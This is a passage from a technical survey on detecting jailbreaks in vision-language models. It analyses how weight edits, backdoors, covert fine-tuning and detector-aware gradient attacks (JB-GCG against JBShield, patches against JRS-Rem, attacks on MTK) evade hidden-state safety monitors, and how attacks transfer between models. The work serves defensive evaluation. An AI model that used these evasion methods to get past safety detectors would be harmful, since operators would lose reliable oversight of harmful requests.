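C(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* describes training these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. An autoencoder then learns from 320 safe inputs the pattern of probabilities across layers, and the detector flags any input whose pattern the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

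If an attacker changes the VLM's weights, the same input produces a different hidden state, e + δ. The classifier still uses the old w and b, so the quantity inside the sigmoid shifts by w · δ. Suppose a harmful request gives w · e + b = 2 in the clean model, or a probability of 88%. Suppose also that its hidden state extends 4 units along the refusal direction and that each unit adds 1.5 to the total. An edit that removed only this component would lower the total from 2 to −4 and the probability to about 2%, so the classifier would rate the request as safe even though it was just as harmful.

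HiddenDetect seems especially vulnerable to such an edit. Its score measures how strongly the hidden states lean towards words such as "sorry", and a change that stops the model refusing may also remove that leaning. RTV, Derya and Sunar's detector for text-only models, also relies on a refusal direction, along with a mean and covariance that the defender calculates from the model's hidden states. Derya and Sunar assume that the defender doesn't retrain the model, so these stored values continue to fit it. The values might not fit if someone else retrained the model.

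The error can also go the other way. If MCD's training examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, a shift of 1 in that direction counts as 10 units, which could make ordinary inputs look malicious or malicious ones look ordinary. An operator would see from a sudden rise in false alarms that something had changed, but a well-made backdoor would give no such sign, since the model should behave almost normally until the trigger appears.

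Some evidence suggests that hidden states remain useful for detection after an attack on the weights. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness representation, and a detector that read it continued to work. Such a detector may therefore survive changes that would defeat one based on refusal. However, the experiments covered text-only models and fine-tuning that did not target the detector. An attacker with the detector's weights could add its score to the fine-tuning loss and train the model to hide the signal.

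Backdoors can leave traces in hidden states as well. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of backdoor in four open language models and trained a classifier to detect when a trigger was present. The version that used the full hidden states from selected layers was right on 99% to 100% of test inputs. A lighter version that only counted strongly active neurons was right on 78% to 100%.

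However, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on hidden states from the backdoored models, using 800 inputs with the known triggers and 800 without. An operator who had those examples would already know about the backdoor. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain enough information to reveal a trigger, but not that a detector calibrated on a clean model would flag one. Recalibrating on the altered model wouldn't solve the problem either if none of the calibration inputs contained the trigger.

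### What an external detector can still see

A detector with its own weights avoids this mismatch. SelfGuard and JailDAM score the picture and text with a separate CLIP encoder, so a plain harmful request gets the same score however the VLM has been changed. This fails if the VLM and the detector load the same CLIP file, because a backdoor in that file affects both.

Detectors that don't use the protected model's internal states may be less accurate. In Hua and colleagues' test, a simple classifier that used features from FLAVA, a general image-and-text encoder, had an AUROC of only 0.617, and the improved version of JailDAM flagged 24.4% of harmless inputs at its chosen threshold. RCS did better using LLaVA's own hidden states. However, all these results come from unaltered models, and the ranking could change if someone altered LLaVA.

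An external detector may also catch the trigger itself. Zhou and colleagues compared their classifier with ONION, which deletes words that make a prompt improbable under a separate language model. At its strictest setting, ONION eliminated 97.6% of backdoors triggered by a single rare word and 76.4% of those triggered by a phrase of common words. It also deleted an average of 22% of the words in the prompts, which would spoil many ordinary requests.

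Detectors that judge the VLM's answer have an advantage here, because harmful text is harmful whichever weights produced it. JailGuard is an exception. It treats agreement between answers as a sign of safety, and a model that has stopped refusing may comply with every altered copy of an input. Some attacks already escaped JailGuard this way on unmodified models, and removing the refusals could make this the normal result for harmful requests.

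An attacker can also change the model to defeat detectors of both inputs and outputs. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to understand encoded harmful requests and answer them in the same code. The altered model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and classifiers that checked its inputs and outputs did not flag the encoded text. This is the best evidence that an attacker can change the model instead of searching for evasive inputs, because the fine-tuning taught the model the code that hid the requests and answers. The study covered only text, and a detector could still flag text for being unreadable, though this would cause some false alarms.

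### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved limits on an operator's ability to find a backdoor by examining a model before deploying it. Their theorems concern classifiers and use "undetectable" in a cryptographic sense, meaning that no test that runs in a reasonable amount of time can do noticeably better than guessing.

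One theorem covers an inspector who can only send inputs. It shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message in a way that others can check but can't forge. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. If it does, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would require the inspector to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. However, someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

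The other main theorem covers an inspector who has the weights and the training data. For this inspector, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

| Pr[D(f) = 1] − Pr[D(f′) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

where f is an honestly trained model, f′ is a backdoored one, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the security parameter n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a learning method called random Fourier features, in which a network's first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. The malicious trainer uses honest data and the normal training procedure, but draws the random first layer from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the classifier's answer by altering the input slightly.

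The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have linked it to lattice problems that they believe no efficient algorithm can solve (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The researchers also proved a similar result for another kind of simple network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

If its assumption holds, the weight-inspection theorem shows that no efficient method of inspecting weights can find every backdoor in every kind of model. No version of the theorem covers VLMs, which have many layers that all change during training, so it doesn't show that backdoors in VLMs are undetectable. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal any change to the file, but that doesn't help if the person who trained the model planted the backdoor from the start.

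The theorems also do not rule out a detector that runs while the model is in use. The inspector in the proofs has to find the backdoor without an example of the trigger, whereas a runtime detector receives the trigger together with the harmful request. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to neutralise some backdoors without finding them, by averaging a classifier's outputs over random inputs close to the one it receives. This works if the correct answer rarely changes between nearby inputs, which is a reasonable assumption for many image labels but harder to apply to written answers.

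## Do detectors withstand gradient attacks aimed at them?

Researchers have broken several detectors that read hidden states by optimising inputs against the model and its detector together, but a few defences kept the attacks' success rate low. A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because it can mean that the defence is hard to evade or that the attack was weak. Derya and Sunar recount that Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that gradient attacks can get past monitors of a model's hidden states while the model still gives harmful output.

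### JBShield and its two conditions

JBShield, a detector for text-only models, computes two scores from hidden states at the last input position. The toxic score measures how far the input differs from harmless requests in the way that harmful ones do. The jailbreak score measures how far it differs from plain harmful requests in the way that known jailbreaks do. JBShield flags an input only if

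s_toxic ≥ τ_toxic and s_jailbreak ≥ τ_jailbreak

The second condition keeps JBShield from flagging plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse anyway. It also makes evasion easier, since an attacker has to bring only one of the two scores below its threshold.

JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for versions of GCG that they had altered to evade it. They did not describe the attack's loss in detail or release its code, so in May 2026 Derya and Sunar built their own attack. Their attacker has the weights and gradients of Llama-3-8B, along with JBShield's stored directions and thresholds. It can only add a suffix to each request and has at most 600 steps to optimise the suffix. Derya and Sunar used 100 requests from HarmBench and a judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of how well models refuse.

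They first tried suppressing the model's refusal without considering the detector. This produced candidate suffixes for 98 requests, but the toxic score gave away 91 of them, and only 6 requests succeeded. Next they optimised against JBShield's scores alone. Lowering the toxic score was much more useful than lowering the jailbreak score, which led to evasion but no harmful output. Their final attack, JB-GCG, combined the two aims:

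L(x) = R(x) + cos²(v(x), v_toxic)

R measures how strongly the model's hidden state points towards refusal, v(x) is the direction in which the input differs from harmless requests, and v_toxic is JBShield's stored toxic direction. Squaring the cosine makes the second term flat near zero, so once the toxic score is low, the optimiser can mainly reduce refusal.

JB-GCG succeeded on 53.4% of candidates in its best setting and 46.2% on average across five settings. The average was about 43% of all requests, including those for which the attack found no candidate. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every candidate, but JBShield flagged almost none of them because the toxic score was too low. The attack used an average of about 40 of the 600 steps allowed.

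Recalibrating JBShield didn't help. JB-GCG's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% when JBShield was calibrated on 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, so the weakness doesn't come from one unlucky calibration. JBShield can also alter the hidden states of suspicious inputs to push the model towards refusing. With this turned on, JB-GCG still succeeded on 23.5% to 30.7% of candidates.

The attack on JBShield that only lowered the toxic score succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, as many as JB-GCG did in its best setting. Many of these requests apparently didn't require the attack to suppress refusal separately, so Derya and Sunar's counts don't really support their conclusion that a good attack must suppress refusal as well as evade the detector.

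The successful attack shows that JBShield has a serious weakness. The test covered one text-only model, and it doesn't show whether an attacker without access to gradients could find the same weakness.

### Does suppressing refusal make an input look suspicious?

Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), also for text-only models. RTV compares the hidden states with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five input positions, which gives 15 cosine similarities. It then measures how far this set of numbers lies from those of typical harmless requests and typical plain harmful ones, using the same kind of distance as MCD:

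M(x) = min(d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x))

RTV flags an input when M is above a threshold, which the researchers set for an FPR of 5%. The median M was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful requests, and 7.1 for JB-GCG's prompts. With a threshold of about 4.7, RTV flagged all 164 JB-GCG prompts in the test. At an FPR of 1%, it flagged 133 (81%).

JB-GCG was designed against JBShield, so the researchers also tried two attacks on RTV itself, using full knowledge of its stored values and threshold. The first suppressed refusal at layer 18, and the second at layers 18 and 32. Both were allowed up to 600 steps per request on 100 requests. The first succeeded on 4% of requests and the second on 7%, and they used about 13 times as many steps on average as JB-GCG had used against JBShield.

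Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The suffix has to move the hidden state at layer 18 away from refusal so that the model complies, but it also has to make the cosine similarities match those of harmless requests to get past RTV. They argue that these aims require opposite changes at layer 18, so a suffix can achieve both only for requests that already look fairly harmless. If they are right, a better optimiser wouldn't help much, just as no choice of λ helped in the earlier toy case when the attacker's budget was too small.

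But the definition of the refusal direction suggests that the two aims mostly agree. The direction is the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests average +1 along this direction and harmless ones −1. Suppressing refusal moves a harmful request from +1 towards −1, which also makes it look more harmless. The researchers' plots reverse the signs, with harmless requests positive and harmful ones negative, but this doesn't create a conflict between the aims.

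A conflict between layers is more plausible. JB-GCG's prompts were about halfway between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32. A suffix that gives a normal value at one layer may give an abnormal one at another, and the attacker needs a normal combination of all 15 values. This would make evasion harder, though not necessarily impossible.

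The attack on RTV may also have contained a mistake. The researchers describe the detector term in its loss as pushing the input towards the harmless group, but the formula they print is

λ / (d_harmless(x)² + 0.000001)

This term gets smaller as the distance grows. With the researchers' chosen λ of 0.1, an input at a typical harmless distance of 2.7 adds about 0.014 to the loss, while one at 7.1, which RTV would flag, adds only 0.002. Minimising the loss would therefore push inputs slightly away from the harmless group. The formula may be a misprint, but the researchers tried five values of λ on 20 requests and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hurting the attack.

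The attack also aimed only at the harmless group, although RTV passes anything close to either group. An attacker could instead look for a suffix that makes RTV group the prompt with plain harmful requests but still gets the model to answer. This seems worth trying, since JB-GCG's prompts drifted towards the harmful group in the last layer.

The thirteenfold difference in computation depends heavily on the limit of 600 steps, which most requests reached without success. When the stronger attack succeeded, it took 181 steps on average. A longer run would have used more computation and might have succeeded more often. The 7% rate is also uncertain because only 100 requests were tested, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%.

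A simpler attack may already do better. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request until it works, and it needs no gradients. RTV missed 42% of 50 PAIR prompts, even though they weren't adapted to it. The researchers didn't report how many of the missed prompts produced harmful answers, but if one in six did, PAIR would match the best gradient attack's 7%. That possibility is another reason to doubt that 7% is close to the best an attacker could do.

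### An image patch against JRS-Rem

JRS-Rem is a defence for VLMs, and its developers tested it with a gradient attack through the image. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, start from the observation that adding a picture to a harmful request often makes a VLM answer it. They run the VLM with and without the picture and calculate the difference Δh between the two hidden states at the last input position. They then compare this difference with a jailbreak direction d, which runs from the average hidden state of refused requests to that of successful jailbreaks:

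s(x) = (Δh · d) / ‖Δh‖

If s is above 0.2 at some layer, JRS-Rem removes the part of Δh along d before the VLM chooses its first token. It is a mitigation rather than a detector, because it never flags or blocks an input. But like a detector, it acts only when s passes a threshold, so an attacker can try to keep s low. The natural measure of success is the share of requests that produce harmful answers with the defence on.

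Wei and colleagues have good evidence that the direction matters. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES, a dataset of 750 harmful requests with matching images. Removing the component along d reduced the success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. They also added the component to requests that LLaVA had refused, taken from HADES and a second dataset. Up to 80.1% of these became jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. This supports the view that the attacker faces a real conflict, because the change that causes many jailbreaks also triggers the defence.

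In their attack, a patch with unrestricted pixel values replaced the top quarter of each image. The attacker had the VLM's weights, the jailbreak directions, the threshold and the removal rule. The loss rewarded ten compliant openings and penalised values of s above 0.18, which is slightly below the threshold. The researchers used a smooth approximation of the switch that turns removal on and ran PGD for 3,000 steps at each of three penalty weights. A single patch had to work for all 100 sampled HADES examples, and the researchers measured success on the same 100.

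| Patch | JRS-Rem | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised without regard to JRS-Rem | Off | 79% |
| Optimised without regard to JRS-Rem | On | 12% |
| Optimised against JRS-Rem, weight 0.1 | On | 14% |
| Optimised against JRS-Rem, weight 1 | On | 6% |
| Optimised against JRS-Rem, weight 10 | On | 12% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that optimising against JRS-Rem gave the attacker only a limited advantage. That is true of these patches, but the results don't show that any of them worked. On the wider HADES dataset, ordinary images with no patch produced harmful answers 84.9% of the time without JRS-Rem and 12.4% with it, and the patches did about as well. Without JRS-Rem, LLaVA already answered most of these requests, so a patch had little room to increase the rate.

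The roughly 12% of attacks that succeeded with the defence on were probably requests that JRS-Rem fails to stop anyway. When the researchers lowered the threshold to zero, so that JRS-Rem acted on any positive score, 11.4% still got through. An attack that kept the score below 0.2 without spoiling the jailbreak would have returned the success rate to around 79%. None of the patches came close, either because no such patch exists or because the optimiser didn't find one.

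The results for different penalty weights suggest a possible problem with the optimiser. An attacker who knows about JRS-Rem can always use a patch made without regard to it, so a well-run attack should succeed at least as often as that patch. With a penalty weight of 1, the attack succeeded half as often, though the difference is only six requests and could be chance. The researchers also report each patch separately, but a real attacker could try all three. At least one of the three worked on between 14% and 32% of requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

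Finding a single patch that works for 100 requests is also hard. An attacker who wants one harmful answer could optimise an image for that answer alone, as Carlini and colleagues did.

Because the score is a ratio, an attacker may be able to lower it by increasing the shift in unrelated directions, without reducing the shift along the jailbreak direction. If a picture shifts the hidden state by 2 units along the jailbreak direction and 4 units in unrelated directions, the score is 2/√(2² + 4²), or about 0.45, and JRS-Rem acts. If the unrelated shift grows to 12 units, the score falls to about 0.16 and JRS-Rem does nothing. Such a large unrelated shift might ruin the answer, and the penalty in the researchers' loss could already have led the optimiser to this solution if it was easy to reach. A test that aimed directly for a large unrelated shift would be more convincing.

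There is therefore fairly strong evidence that JRS-Rem's direction causes jailbreaks, but weak evidence that an attacker can't get around JRS-Rem. The test also leaves out attacks that change both the text and the image. JRS-Rem isn't meant to stop jailbreaks that use text alone.

### Attacks on MTK and four older detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed MTK, tested it against an attacker with full access in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026). They also attacked four older detectors, which makes the result for MTK easier to interpret. All the attacks used only text, on the chat models Llama-2 and Vicuna, including the attack on HiddenDetect, which Jiang and colleagues designed for VLMs. MTK's results on VLMs come from static tests.

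The attacks optimised a GCG suffix with the loss

L = (1 − λ) L_jailbreak + λ L_evasion

where the second term depends on the detector. For HiddenDetect it was simply the detector's own score. GradSafe was more awkward, because its score already contains gradients and the attacker has to differentiate them again. The other two older detectors were SaP, which draws a boundary around safe hidden states, and HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer.

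Zhang and colleagues aimed for a 5% false positive rate on 200 benign prompts for each detector. They describe a test set of 500 attack prompts. They estimate joint success by multiplying the share of prompts that produced harmful output by the share that went unflagged. The last column below instead gives the range of joint success rates consistent with those two shares. The results are for Llama-2.

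| Detector | Ordinary GCG prompts flagged | Detector-aware prompts flagged | Detector-aware prompts with harmful output | Possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% | 77–81% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% | 45–57% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 62% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 67% | 39–67% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 72% | 0–24% |

The four older detectors failed, and on Vicuna they flagged none of the detector-aware prompts. GradSafe's failure shows that using a score built from gradients doesn't protect a detector if the attacker can still differentiate that score.

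MTK did much better. At each layer, it ranks 1,600 stored examples, half of them benign, by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. A benign prompt should have benign neighbours at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to move between the two groups. A standard outlier detector then flags unusual sequences of ranks. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't use their gradient.

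The researchers therefore wrote three substitute losses. The first pulled the prompt's hidden states towards all the benign examples, the second towards only the nearest one, and the third towards the benign examples and away from the malicious ones. They ran each on Llama-2 for 1,000 rounds of optimisation at nine values of λ. MTK flagged 85% of the prompts on average.

Much of that average comes from attacks that never worked. With the second loss, six of the nine values of λ produced no jailbreaks, and MTK flagged every prompt from those six. Flagging prompts that the model refuses should not count in a detector's favor. Without the second loss, the average is 80%.

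Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. With the first loss and a λ of 0.8, MTK flagged only 52% of prompts, and 38% produced harmful output. Zhang and colleagues multiply the 48% that evaded detection by that 38% to get a joint success rate of 18%, but the true rate could be between zero and 38%.

The sample may also have been small. All nine detection rates for the third loss, such as 76%, 81% and 95%, match whole numbers out of 21 after rounding, which would be a strange coincidence with 500 prompts. If the sample was 21 prompts, the 76% in the table stands for 16 of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 92%.

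A stronger attack could use a substitute loss to find candidate swaps and MTK's real score to choose among them, because GCG tests its candidates before choosing one. The jumps in the score would then matter much less. Zhang and colleagues don't describe trying this, but they say future attacks might defeat MTK by keeping a prompt's hidden states close to benign ones in every layer.

MTK's result is still better evidence than RTV's. The same attack method broke four other detectors, so the researchers evidently knew how to run it, and the third loss targets roughly what MTK measures. MTK is probably harder to evade than HiddenDetect or GradSafe, but a better attack might reach a joint success rate of 20% or more against it.

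### How a small budget can hide a weak detector

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports a failed attack that provides almost no evidence about the detector. The detector is a state-space model, a network that reads a prompt one token at a time and updates a running summary. It takes its token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model with no safety training, and flags a prompt if the final score is above zero. The tests used text only.

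The first attack changed the embeddings directly. It took 100 gradient steps on each of 20 harmful prompts, and each prompt's embeddings could move a total distance of at most 0.5. The average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, about 0.2% of the way to the threshold of zero, and no prompt crossed it. Thapliyal attributes this mainly to the distance limit, which was far too small for the attack to reach the threshold.

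Two other attacks in the same paper replaced whole tokens, on 30 prompts with 10 steps each. One used only the detector's score and evaded the detector on 28 prompts. The other used gradients and evaded it on all 30. The detector was the same, so the embedding attack's result reflected the limit on the attacker and, read alone, would give the wrong impression of the detector.

Both token attacks failed on requests inside a role-play template or similar wrapper. Thapliyal suggests that the wrapper spreads the signs of harm over many positions. But the wrapper also lengthens the prompt, so ten steps change a smaller share of it, and the failures could be another result of the small step budget.

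None of the attack tests measured whether the model produced harmful output. Replacing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, in which case the detector would be right to let it through. The 28 and 30 successes are therefore only evasions of the detector, and the rate at which attacks both evade it and produce harmful output could be much lower.

These tests also used an unrealistically low threshold of zero, at which the detector flagged 55.7% of difficult harmless prompts, such as ordinary questions about security or chemistry. Raising the threshold to 2.46 cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99% of harmful prompts. An operator would need a threshold near that level, and an attacker would then have to lower the average score by about 1.2 instead of 3.7.

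### Proof instead of attack

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A proof that covers every possible attack within some limit would not, and Thapliyal derives one for a simple linear version of the state-space classifier. Its running summary x after t tokens is

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

where uₜ is the embedding of token t, and A and B are matrices of learned weights. Suppose that an attacker can change every number in every embedding by up to δ. Each token then adds some uncertainty to the summary, and A carries part of the earlier uncertainty forward. If ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, is below 1, the uncertainty shrinks at each step before the next token adds more. It can never exceed

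δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

With δ = 0.001 and ‖B‖ = 1, this limit is 0.01 if ‖A‖ is 0.9 and 0.1 if ‖A‖ is 0.99. If ‖A‖ is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit, and the uncertainty can keep growing as the prompt gets longer. If the whole range of possible scores lies on the correct side of the threshold, no attack within δ can change the decision.

Thapliyal trained a small toxic-comment classifier with a penalty that kept ‖A‖ just below 1. For a δ of 0.0001, the method proved that the decision was safe for 59% of correctly labelled comments, compared with 41% without the penalty. For a δ of 0.001, the share fell to 26%. Even a one-letter typo usually changes an embedding by more than 0.0001, so these guarantees cover only tiny changes.

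The proof doesn't apply to the jailbreak detector, which is not linear. This approach might suit images better in one respect, because limits on pixel changes are easy to state and an attacker who plants an image in someone else's input may have to stay within one. But the calculation would have to cover the vision encoder and, for a hidden-state detector, many layers of the language model. It also wouldn't apply to a user who can upload any image.

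### What would settle the question

The text-only results give good reason to expect that gradient attacks will also weaken VLM detectors with smooth scores. HiddenDetect's score, SelfGuard's CLIP features and, at nearly every point, RCS's distances can be differentiated with respect to the pixels. Since pixels are easier to optimise than tokens, an image attack on HiddenDetect should be easier than the text attack that reduced its detection rate to 4%, though that remains to be shown.

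A convincing test would first check the attack's two aims separately. With the detector switched off, the attack should jailbreak the VLM on requests that it refuses when they come with an ordinary picture. With the harmful answer left out of the loss, the attack should bring the detector's score below the threshold. If both work nearly every time but the combined attack nearly always fails, the two aims may conflict. The test of JRS-Rem lacked the first check, because LLaVA answered most of the requests anyway. RTV shows this pattern, since the attacks suppressed refusal on 95% of requests and RTV lets through about 97% of plain harmful requests. The attack on RTV still needs a loss whose gradient clearly leads toward a successful attack.

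The testers should then make the combined attack as strong as they reasonably can. They could optimise a separate image for each request, start from several different images and let the text change too. For detectors such as SALLIE and MTK, whose scores change in jumps, they could use the real score to choose among candidates. They should continue the attack until further steps produce no more joint successes, and also run a search without gradients as a check.

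Testers can also check whether their attack can find a known weakness. They could build a copy of the detector that ignores one layer, or that passes any image containing a particular faint pattern, and run the same attack on it without using their knowledge of the weakness. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure on the real detector is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

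Sample size matters most when an attack fails. The tests of RTV and JRS-Rem used only 100 requests for each attack, too few to show a success rate below 1% even if every attempt had failed. Larger tests take a lot of compute for text but much less for images, so most groups that can run a 7-billion-parameter VLM could also run a test with several hundred separately optimised images.

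## Do gradients from one model help against another?

An operator who hosts a private VLM can keep its gradients secret, but anyone can use a public VLM's gradients to craft attack images and send them to the private one. If those images usually work, white-box results apply almost directly to hosted systems, but if they rarely work, the results apply mostly to cases where someone has stolen the weights.

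An attacker who gets no feedback from the target depends entirely on this kind of transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), which studies CLIP-type models, still calls improving transfer a fundamental challenge. An attacker who can see replies has an easier task because they can send several images and keep whichever works.

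### Transfer to a model, a detector or both

In model transfer, an image optimised on one VLM elicits harmful answers from another. In detector transfer, an input optimised to evade one detector also evades another. In joint transfer, a single input elicits harmful answers and evades the detector on a system whose weights the attacker has never had.

Most published results cover only model transfer, because the target has no detector, so they provide little evidence about joint transfer. Text attacks that Derya and Sunar aimed only at a model's refusal remained easy to detect, and the same could be true of image attacks. Joint transfer, like joint success, has to be counted directly because it can't be calculated from the separate rates for the model and the detector.

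### A large search that mostly failed

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against model transfer. The researchers used more than 40 open VLMs, mainly from the Prismatic collection, whose models differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each 512 by 512 pixel image for 50,000 steps and describe no limit on how much the pixel values could change. Claude 3 Opus, the main judge, rated how harmful and useful each answer was, and the researchers compared these ratings with those for the image before optimisation.

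Every image optimised against a single VLM jailbroke that VLM, typically within 500 steps. It had little or no effect on any other VLM, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The researchers also optimised images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each of these images worked on all eight VLMs in its group but on none outside it.

Images transferred only between closely related VLMs. Four VLMs started from identical weights, and three of them trained on all of the fourth's data plus some extra. An image made for the fourth raised the other three's harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the fourth itself. Images also transferred to later versions of the same VLM, but the effect faded with further training. After two more passes through the training data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% for an ordinary image.

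Attacking eight closely related VLMs at once raised the score close to its maximum on most of the other related models. The attack still failed on one VLM that had an extra training stage that updated only the projector. An operator who hosts a lightly modified open VLM should therefore expect images made on the public version to work at least some of the time, though more extensive retraining might stop them.

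### Why images might not carry over

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failures by distinguishing changes to a network's input from changes to the vectors inside it. Consider a network that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into H numbers and w contains their weights. A second network could rotate the vector φ(x) and adjust its weights to compensate, so that it gave the same output for every input. Any change to x would then affect both networks equally. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is a matrix that describes the rotation.

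Suppose that the attacker chooses the best δ for the first network and that the rotation is random. The average size of the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is then roughly

√(2 / πH)

With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM's language model much like a change to its internal vectors, because each projector converts images in its own way. Among the VLMs they could compare, no two had similar vectors just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised those vectors directly against a language model, the attacks did transfer. An outsider can't do this to a hosted VLM, because it accepts images but not vectors.

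Text differs from images because language models process it more similarly. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others, without any images. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and it seemed higher when the target had the same language model as the VLMs used for optimisation. An attacker with a surrogate VLM may therefore do better by optimising text, even though images are easier to optimise with the target's own gradients.

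The theory doesn't rule out image transfer. Pixels are the input to the whole VLM, so two VLMs that responded identically to every picture would be vulnerable to the same image attacks. Real VLMs respond differently to strange, optimised pictures, but there may be others to which they respond similarly.

### Later attacks that did transfer

*JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 94.32% with the target's weights and 67.28% without them, including 75.24% on GPT-4o. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that an image tuned on one VLM's vision encoder succeeded 44.3% of the time across nine VLMs it had not been tuned on.

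JailBound alters both the text and the image, so its 67.28% doesn't show how much the image contributed. Given Gupta and colleagues' results, the text may account for much of that figure.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) make enough comparisons to separate the two in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL and tested it on other VLMs, together with extra wording that encourages the model to comply. They made one version of the image without constraints and another with constraints meant to stop it from relying on quirks of Qwen2-VL. The table gives the share of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, that produced harmful answers.

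| VLM | Request alone | Extra wording, no image | Extra wording and unconstrained image | Extra wording and constrained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source of the gradients) | 0% | 10% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 80% | 93% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone had almost the same effect as the wording and image together, so that result is weak evidence of transfer even though it looks like the best in the table. The image made a large difference on the other three unseen VLMs. Some of that difference could come from adding any picture, since Wei and colleagues observed that ordinary pictures can weaken refusals. But the unconstrained image was also a picture and did much worse, so these results are good evidence of real transfer between models, including to GLM-4.1V,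 which comes from a different developer.

Results on commercial models were weaker. The image and wording produced harmful answers to 32% of requests on average, compared with 20% for the requests alone. The targets were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models that their developers have since surpassed. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on about 50 requests, too few to show a clear gain on any single model, though the combined gain is unlikely to be chance. Cui and colleagues also excluded the most harmful requests from this test. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with larger surrogates and worsened with larger targets. These results may therefore overstate how well an image made on a small open VLM would work on a leading commercial one.

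### The ATLAS challenge

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a 2025 competition in which 86 teams competed to jailbreak VLMs with pairs of images and text. In the first phase, teams had the weights of Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B and wrote attacks for 180 harmful requests. The best 20 teams advanced to a second phase with new, harder requests and a third model that the organisers kept hidden.

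A language model judged whether each answer was harmful and matched the request, and a team's score was its average success rate over the models. Two of the three models in the second phase, which the organisers call black-box, were still the open ones, so a team that always succeeded on those two and never on the hidden model would have scored 66.67.

The team that led after the first phase, with 96.95, scored 66.22 in the second. It may have failed completely on the hidden model, or it may have found the new requests harder on all three models. The eventual winner scored 93.56. If that is a plain average across the three models, the winner must have succeeded on at least about 81% of requests to the hidden model, because perfect scores on the other two would contribute only 200 of the 281 percentage points needed. By the same calculation, at least six teams succeeded on more than 40% of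 requests to the hidden model.

Some attacks therefore transferred very well, but this is weak evidence on whether gradients from one model help against another. The winners hid requests in flowcharts and similar diagrams, which they combined with persuasive text. Such an attack works because different VLMs can all read a diagram, and it needs no gradients from any of them. The scoring Ying and colleagues describe also includes no detector, so ATLAS measured only transfer between models.

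### Transfer between detectors

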